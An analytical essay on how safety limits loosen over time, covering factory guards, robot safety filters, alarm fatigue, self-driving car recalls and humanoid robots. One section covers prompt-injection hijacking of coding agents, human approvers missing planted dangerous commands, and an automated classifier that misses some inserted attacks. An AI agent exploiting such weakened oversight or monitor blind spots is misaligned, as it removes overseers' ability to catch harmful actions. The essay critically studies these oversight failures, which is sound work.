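German accident insurers have better evidence on motives, because most of the machines they examined had not hurt anyone. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) surveyed 940 people, mostly inspectors and safety specialists, about guards on metalworking machines. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed nearly 37% of the guards, at least temporarily. This figure is an average of opinions, although the insurers' association later wrote that the study had proved it, and the companies' own safety specialists put it at just under a third. Of the reasons respondents gave for bypassing, 43% concerned saving time or raising output. Inspectors also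 examined 202 machines with bypassed guards. When workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. But the operators were often responding to bad design. Among machines with guards bypassed for set-up or automatic running, 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the work with the guard in place. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) reports that workers experience such guards as harassment.

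### 100,000 false stops for each dangerous command

The pressure on a robot's safety filter is especially lopsided because people see one of its two kinds of error far more often than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot in the example fleet makes one false stop every ten hours. The fleet runs four million hours a year, so it would make 400,000 false stops, or about 100,000 for each of its roughly four dangerous commands.

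The cost of false stops appears in somebody's budget. If a worker needs two minutes to walk over and restart the robot, a year's false stops take about 13,300 hours, the work of seven or eight full-time employees. A prevented injury doesn't appear in the budget, because when the filter blocks a dangerous command, the robot halts and a worker restarts it, just as after any other stop.

The table adds one more assumption, that each tenfold rise in the miss probability cuts the false stops in half.

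| Miss probability | False stops per year | Staff hours spent on them | Expected injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 13,300 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6,700 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3,300 | 0.4 |

Going from 0.1% to 1% saves about 6,700 hours a year and adds 0.036 expected injuries, or 185,000 hours per additional injury. Going from 1% to 10% saves half as much time and adds ten times as many expected injuries, or about 9,300 hours per additional injury. A manager who could see the whole table might accept the first change and refuse the second. But the company's accounts include only the two middle columns, where both changes look like improvements.

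Safety limits can loosen without anyone being reckless. Denney and Pai describe relaxed protections as an operational tradeoff rather than a deliberate attempt to subvert safety, and compare them to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit. Uber's developers also had an understandable reason for suppressing emergency braking in their self-driving test cars, since false alarms would have made the cars brake unnecessarily.

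### A better planner makes the filter look useless

Let d be the number of dangerous commands per robot-hour, f the number of false stops per robot-hour, and m the miss probability. The share of all stops that prevent an injury is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + f]

For the example fleet, d is one in a million and f is one in ten, so about one stop in 100,000 is real. If engineers improve the planner until it issues a tenth as many dangerous commands, and the number of false stops stays the same, about one stop in a million is real.

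Many false stops would remain, because passers-by, coats on chairs and flickering sensors would cause them whatever the planner did. A better planner might prevent others by keeping the arm further from people. If half of the false stops depend on the planner and also fall by 90%, the fleet would have 220,000 false stops and 0.4 dangerous commands a year, which is still 550,000 false stops for every dangerous command.

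The filter therefore seems like more of a nuisance as the planner improves. Operators who conclude they need it less are partly right. If the planner issues a tenth as many dangerous commands, a filter that misses 1% of them leads to the same expected number of injuries as one that missed 0.1% before, so a better planner can justify a looser filter.

It is hard to know whether the planner is ten times better, and whether the next software update will undo the improvement while the looser limits stay in place. If the company could count dangerous commands reliably, it would find out fairly quickly. Assuming the commands are independent, a year with none has a 67% chance at the new rate and a 2% chance at the old one. But counting them means picking a handful of real stops out of hundreds of thousands of false ones, and people are bad at taking each stop seriously and at noticing the rare one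 that matters.

### Responding to alarms that are mostly false

Alarm designers usually try to miss as little as possible, so they set alarms to go off at even a slight deviation. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the result as a "cry wolf" problem. Most of the alarms are false, so operators lose trust in the system and respond more slowly or less often.

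In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people's work on a computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms. Someone who did the same with the example fleet would look into one stop in 100,000.

Studies of drivers have had less consistent results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes for hazards with the aid of warning sounds. When the errors included false alarms as well as misses, participants ignored the sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Some of the earlier simulator studies the paper reviews found that drivers complied less as false alarms increased, but others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In one study,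 false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

These experiments support the claim that false alarms can destroy trust, but they don't show how much trust a given reduction in false alarms would restore. A company that halved its false stops would still have 50,000 for each dangerous command, far outside the range the experiments covered.

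Unlike an alarm, a filter stops the robot whether or not people trust the filter. Distrust affects what people do afterwards, such as restarting the robot without looking around or approving looser settings at the next review.

### Searching for rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a simple imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

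Later experiments found the same effect, sometimes with higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. It also reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity only partly explains those two figures, because tumours can be faint and people try to hide weapons.

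The effect gets stronger as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses are hasty key presses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer. People may also give up searching too early when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested whether inattention explains the misses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). Sixty participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter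 of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search. Those whose minds had wandered missed more targets, especially in the group that seldom saw one.

In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The statistical model that best fitted the missed targets left rarity out, but given two decades of other evidence, Dewis and colleagues concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too. The study also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had been paying attention.

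Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at. The researchers' own method worked better. They tested 102 students on 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target, and added 50 displays with feedback after each answer. For about half of the students, all 50 added displays contained a target and were scattered through the test. The others saw them in a single block, and only half contained a target. Both versions helped students find a larger share of the targets in the original 250 displays. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers had added more often.

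Suppose an employee reviews the example fleet's stops to count the injuries the filter prevented. Only four stops, or 0.001% of the total, are real, which makes them 150 times rarer than the rarest class of items in the game. Even if the reviewer spotted all four, mistaking false stops for real ones would inflate the count. Students in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues reported a target that wasn't there about 1% of the time. At that rate, the reviewer would add about 4,000 false stops to the four real ones. Software could help by discarding stops where nobody was within the arm's reach, but someone would first have to decide that the count was worth paying for.

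### What pushes the other way

Limits do sometimes tighten, and the people who set them can have good reasons to be strict. Alarm designers choose cautious thresholds because they will be blamed for a missed danger, while someone else has to put up with the false alarms. A manufacturer that sells its robots is in a similar position. The customer has to deal with each interruption and so has the opposite incentive, while a company that both builds and operates its robots has both incentives. Whether a limit tightens or loosens therefore depends on who can change it and which kind of error that person has to bear.

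Liability could in principle correct the imbalance. Suppose an injury costs the company $2 million and an hour of staff time costs $40. Raising the miss probability from 0.1% to 1% would save about $267,000 a year in staff time and add $72,000 in expected injury costs. Raising it to 10% would save another $133,000 but add another $720,000. A company that counted both would stop at 1%. But the company sees the savings every month and pays for an injury in a single large claim years later, possibly after the manager who approved the change has left the job.

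An insurer can turn that distant claim into a yearly premium, and it sees more injuries than any one company does. A hundred fleets like the example would injure about 40 people a year at a miss probability of 10%, and fewer than one person every two years at 0.1%. The insurer would notice the difference even if most of its customers had clean records. But unless it knew how each company had set its filters, it couldn't charge the riskier ones more, and the careful companies would help pay for their claims.

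Inspections can also reduce injuries. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Amelia Haviland and colleagues, also in 2012, studied factories in Pennsylvania and found that inspections that led to a fine reduced injuries by 19 to 24% a year over the following two years. Inspections without a fine had no such effect. Both studies measured injuries, but a robot fleet may lose most of its safety margin before anyone is hurt, so an inspector would have to check the filter's settings against the approved ones.

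Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. Between 2020 and 2022, German accident insurers surveyed 839 people, again mostly safety specialists, about bypassed guards. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports that estimates of the share of machines with bypassed guards averaged 33% at companies where a manager had tolerated bypassing, and 22.9% where none had. This is only a correlation, and managers may tolerate more bypassing where the machines are badly designed. Of the respondents, 57% thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had increased. The decline may be real, since standards had begun to address the problem after the 2006 study, but safety specialists may also be inclined to believe that their work is succeeding. Comparing the average estimate for all machines, 27.2%, with the earlier 37% can't show whether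 bypassing declined, because the newer survey covered all industries and counted machines instead of guards.

Professional pride is a weaker force when it depends on individuals. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger and lost the argument, and OceanGate dismissed the director who reported flaws in its hull. Pride may work better when the whole organization shares it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes research on "high reliability organizations", which run hazardous operations for long periods without major accidents. These organizations put safety first, train continually, often in simulators, and encourage staff to watch for signs of trouble. According to the theory, these practices slow drift but don't stop it, because a good safety record still leads to complacency. The evidence is biased because researchers chose these organizations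 for their good records.

Accidents are the most reliable trigger for tighter limits. After losing Challenger, NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and a metal lip to limit the joint's rotation. The shuttle flew another 110 times without a booster joint failing. But NASA's general wariness faded, and 17 years after Challenger the agency lost Columbia to a different problem that it had learned to accept.

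Rasmussen expected the benefit of a safety campaign to fade once it ends, because the pressure to cut costs and effort never stops. He gives no figure for how quickly the benefit disappears. Added margin may not last either, since people tend to adapt by working closer to the new limit. Rasmussen cites radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. The redesigned joint held up partly because nobody could trade its extra metal for a faster launch schedule. A filter's limits are numbers in software, and an authorized engineer can change them back in minutes.

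## Limits loosened in self-driving cars and software agents

Companies already run self-driving cars and software agents in large fleets, and they have loosened several of the limits on them, mostly for the usual reasons, such as false alarms, delays and the wish to expand. But few of these cases are clear examples of normalization of deviance, because the companies seldom needed a long clean record to persuade themselves to loosen a limit.

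| Case | Limit loosened | Reason | What followed | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test cars, 2017–18 | Emergency braking; second operator | Radar conflicts, false alarms, more cars on the road | A pedestrian died | Yes, within nine months |
| Tesla, 2020–22 | Full stop at stop signs | Tesla judged it safe in some conditions | Recall; no known crashes | Yes, after talks with the regulator |
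| Waymo driving style, 2025 | Caution in traffic | Timid cars disrupted traffic | Reports of close passes and illegal turns | No sign of it |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Waiting for a stopped bus | None; side effect of an update | 12 citations, recall | Yes, but violations continued |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A person's approval of each action | Tests in which people missed most dangerous commands | An automated check became the default | No |

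### Uber's test cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three protections that were missing or weakened that night.

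Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber had earlier given investigators a different reason, which was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

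Uber had also built a one-second delay into its software because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for that second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator got no warning during the delay. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

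The third protection was a second employee in the passenger seat. Uber stopped assigning one in the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet had made it easier to log events. With only one employee in each car, Uber could run more cars.

The car's records show how these decisions combined.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle |
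| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The laser scanner switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classes her as "other", partly in the lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
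| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because Uber's software also kept deceleration from increasing by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, and that the limit Uber adopted later, 20 metres per second squared each second, would have reduced it to a little over 20 mph.

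Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done better. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, the braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the route, the operator had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uneventful lapses like this could make inattention a habit, though one trip isn't enough to tell whether the operator's inattention was getting worse.

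The company's decisions fit normalization less well. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB describes no decision in which Uber cited those trips as a reason to remove a protection. Uber gave technical and operational reasons instead. It also had no safety division or formal safety plan, so nobody was specifically responsible for assessing the combined effect of the three changes.

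Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept Volvo's braking on, dropped the delay and again put two employees in each car. Engineers had solved the radar conflict, which had been solvable all along, by moving Uber's radars to another frequency, and had worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so this doesn't show that the original worry was unfounded.

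### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of its driver-assistance software that could roll through some stop signs. To do so, the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph at a junction where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. It also had to have a good view and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

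The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), discussed the feature with Tesla in January 2022. Tesla then agreed to disable it and recalled 53,822 cars to do so through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

Tesla had written down the conditions under which it thought a full stop was unnecessary, which is more careful than letting a limit loosen gradually. But the car relied on its own sensors to decide whether anyone was there. A full stop provides extra time in case the sensors have missed someone, so it is most useful when the conditions only appear to be met.

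Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so whether the feature counts as a deviation depends on whether it is compared with the law or with common practice.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its early cars were known for being deferential, but by late 2025 the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the newspaper that the change had been necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

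A San Francisco pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an interview with the Journal's reporter, mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Both accounts are anecdotal and draw on the same reporting.

Ludwick's reason is partly about safety. A car that hesitates at every junction can block an ambulance or provoke the driver behind into risky overtaking. But in the terms used for robots, Waymo was changing the planner, not necessarily a filter beneath it. A planner that passes closer to people reduces the safety margin even if the filter's limits stay the same, so an auditor who checked only the filter's settings would miss the change.

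### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

In August 2025, Waymo updated every driverless car in its fleet with software that used a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. Nobody had decided to relax the rule about school buses, but the new predictions let the goal of keeping out of the way override it.

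Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. There had been 12 citations and no collisions. In December the company's safety board reviewed evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a formal recall.

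Waymo's response was nearly the opposite of normalization. It treated harmless violations as a defect and issued a fix within two months, but the violations continued. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes in a letter, five of them after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road.

The protection failed in a different way on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also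 passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Seven or eight months without a citation could mean that later changes worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

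Waymo tightened other limits in 2026. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it restricted the weather in which they could operate, and all affected cars had this interim change by 20 April, according to NHTSA. In another recall that year, NHTSA states, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both restrictions reduced the number of rides the company could provide. They were explicitly temporary, pending a repair, and a repair is a better reason to lift them than a few months without incidents.

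### What Waymo's crash rates can show

By its own figures, Waymo is much safer than human drivers. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The car website MotorBiscuit reports that Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and puts its total distance at 100 million driverless miles.

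If these figures are about right, replacing human drivers with Waymos prevents many injuries, and the assertive version may well do so too. But the figures compare Waymo with human drivers, and assessing normalization of deviance requires comparing Waymo with its own earlier standard. The figures also average over years of driving, much of it in the earlier, more deferential style.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 22 serious-injury crashes over those 100 million miles and Waymo had two, or 91% fewer. If assertive driving then doubled Waymo's rate, it would still be 82% below the human rate. The change would also be hard to detect. Over the next 20 million miles, the expected number of crashes would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of having none would fall from 67% to 45%.

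Waymo could therefore give up half of its advantage over human drivers in serious crashes and still publish excellent figures. That might be a reasonable trade if the service reached more people who would otherwise drive themselves. To judge the trade, an outsider would need crash rates for each software version and counts of more common events, such as minor collisions and hard braking.

### Permission requests in software agents

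A software agent is a language model that can act on a computer, such as by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user by default to approve every command and file change. The user acted as a safety filter, and a request to approve a harmless command was equivalent to a false stop.

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in an essay that the AI industry was normalizing deviance. Language models do not reliably follow instructions, and an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads (prompt injection). Companies still let agents take actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they relax human oversight, and in Rehberger's view they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, the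 software developer Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes conspicuous financial damage.

Attacks differ from the dangerous commands in the robot example because attackers choose when to strike. A year with few attacks may mean only that few people have tried yet, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks will come the next year.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

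That looks like users becoming less careful, but they may instead have learned which requests are safe and which tasks the agent handles well. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

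The interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users mostly interrupted to correct the agent or add technical details, or because it was slow or doing too much, and none of the five most common reasons was to stop something harmful. The rise in automatic approval isn't clear evidence of complacency either. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

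According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do read some of what it shows them, though people can reject a plan just because they would prefer another. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

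Anthropic also ran an experiment directly relevant to the two explanations. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds, as would be expected if they were approving requests out of habit. If they had been learning to tell safe requests from dangerous ones, the rate should have held steady or risen. The decline resembles the way people respond to alarms that are mostly false. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The experiment shows that attention can wear off within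 hours, but it doesn't show that this explains the change over hundreds of sessions.

Researchers could separate habit from learning by following the same users for months and occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous. Users who are learning would approve familiar requests more readily but keep refusing the planted ones, while users acting out of habit would approve both kinds more often. Researchers could also track approvals when users switch to a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task. Well-founded trust should drop for a while, because the old experience no longer fully applies.

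### Replacing the human check

Anthropic responded to these findings by replacing most of the requests with an automated check called auto mode. A second model, the classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March and described the original settings as "purposefully conservative." In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

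This is a large relaxation in terms of how many actions a person approves, but a tightening in terms of the probability of missing a dangerous command. In the experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%.

The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 through, and testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. Six is a small number, but the low rate suggests that adding a tired human to the classifier would catch few of its mistakes.

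Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside company's test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or less than once in 720 attempts, when those models ran with no check at all. The test therefore measured mainly the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about the filter.

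A separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier much harder by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since team and enterprise customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. It also chose an easy standard to beat. Auto mode had to be at least as safe as the average user clicking through requests, and the average user had largely stopped reading them. Almost any replacement looks good when compared with a weakened safeguard. The comparison is still fair here, because few users were likely to start reading every request again. Anthropic continues to recommend human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

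### AI companies' own safety policies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument from AI products to the companies that develop them. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are now at work in the leading AI companies, which write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and where each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards before the next. The incentives they describe are real, but they chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the 737 MAX is a doubtful example of normalization. They also concede that they have no proof, because revised safety policies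 and the departure of safety researchers are consistent with normalization but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that the timing and direction of policy revisions could help distinguish the two.

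## Whether fleets of general-purpose robots would have their limits relaxed

Self-driving cars already drive on public roads, but most humanoid robots with paying customers still work behind barriers. Nobody yet has a long record of how companies adjust these robots' limits around people. Any prediction of whether companies would relax those limits has to rest on where the robots work now, what their operators stand to gain, and which rules apply.

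### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Most public numbers come from the manufacturers. Brett Adcock, chief executive of the Californian company Figure, said in November 2026 that it had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). But robots on their maker's campus are not working for a customer, and Figure has published few deployment numbers. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) gives no total, mentioning only that the fleet of the current model, Figure 03, is growing and that the company has melted down most of its older Figure 02 robots. Figure's claims also need some care, because Fortune (2025) reported that BMW's account of the robots' work there differed from what Adcock had publicized.

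By September 2026, Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids were working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a production version of its Atlas humanoid in January, with deployments at Hyundai and Google DeepMind scheduled for that year.

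Earlier versions of Agility's robot Digit had to stay behind physical barriers, which in factories are typically about waist high, according to a robot maker in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. Agility designed the new model, Digit 5, to work near people without barriers. When the robot detects someone, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Agility is also adding safety equipment from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot instantly. Digit 5 ships in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). American fleets are probably a small part of the total, since China has 95% of the market according to another Koetsier headline from that autumn.

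Chipmakers are selling safety systems too. In June 2026 Nvidia introduced Halos for Robotics, which it calls the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots near people (Knutsson, 2026, *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*).

Once software replaces a fence, the distance between robot and worker depends on settings that, unlike a fence, an engineer can change with an update. Agility is putting new sensors and controls in the fence's place, so removing it doesn't in itself erode the safety margin. But the change makes most of that margin depend on software settings, which are the easiest part to relax.

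The experience so far is weak evidence about work without fences. If Digit's planner issued one dangerous command per million robot-hours, the rate assumed for the example fleet, there would be a 94% chance that it issued none in 65,000 hours. Larger fleets would accumulate hours much faster. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, talks of 150 robots in one warehouse, and the company wants each Digit to work more than 20 hours a day, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). One such warehouse would log about 1.1 million robot-hours a year.

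Robots are further from being ready for homes. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes they had not trained in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Failing to fold a towel isn't dangerous, but a planner that fails this often still meets many situations it can't handle.

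### The safety lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed safety concerns and proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Two months earlier, investors had valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, 2025).

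Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives more detail on the complaint. Gruendel alleges that Figure 02 produced forces in impact tests more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 0.64 centimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. The complaint also accuses Figure of dropping a certification for the emergency stop, and of removing a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. It alleges that executives showed investors a detailed safety plan, then cut it back after the funding round closed.

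Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. A spokesperson called the allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. Gruendel says a review a few weeks before the dismissal was positive, and that Figure's stated reason at the time was a change in business direction. But in June 2025 Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's approach to safety in a post about the robot's battery. As of early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial.

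### A scenario of gradual relaxation

The following scenario and its numbers are invented, and no humanoid company is publicly known to have gone through these steps.

A company puts 20 humanoids in a warehouse for a pilot. Each robot sits down whenever a person comes within 2.0 metres. The engineers chose a cautious distance because they didn't know how people would behave around the robots. Within weeks the site manager complains that the robots sit down every time somebody walks along the next aisle, and that a sitting robot blocks the one behind it.

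The engineers agree to try 1.6 metres at this one site for three months. They update the risk assessment, note that the robots have never touched anybody, and brief the staff. Stops fall by half, nobody is injured during the trial, and the workers say they prefer the new setting.

By then the company has 1,000 robots at 30 sites, and the other managers want the same improvement. The next software update sets every robot to 1.6 metres. Some of the other sites have narrower aisles or let delivery drivers walk through, but nobody repeats the trial there. When the company specifies its next model, the engineers copy 1.6 metres from the current one. A year later somebody proposes 1.36 metres. The review describes this as a 15% reduction, although it is 32% below the distance in the pilot.

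With each robot running 20 hours a day, the trial covered about 36,000 robot-hours. If the planner issued one dangerous command per million hours, there was a 96% chance that it issued none during the trial, so the engineers learned almost nothing about the miss probability from a quarter without incidents.

No one in this scenario acts recklessly, and each step has a precedent. Bajrami and colleagues shortened a protective distance at a working cell by a similar amount, though they lowered the permitted speed to compensate. Waymo sent the update that led to its school-bus violations to every driverless car it had. NASA compared new seal damage with the damage it had last accepted.

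### What would have to be true

The scenario is likely only if five claims are roughly right:

1. Stops cost enough money for someone to want fewer of them.
2. Dangerous commands are rare.
3. The people who set the limits also bear the cost of the stops.
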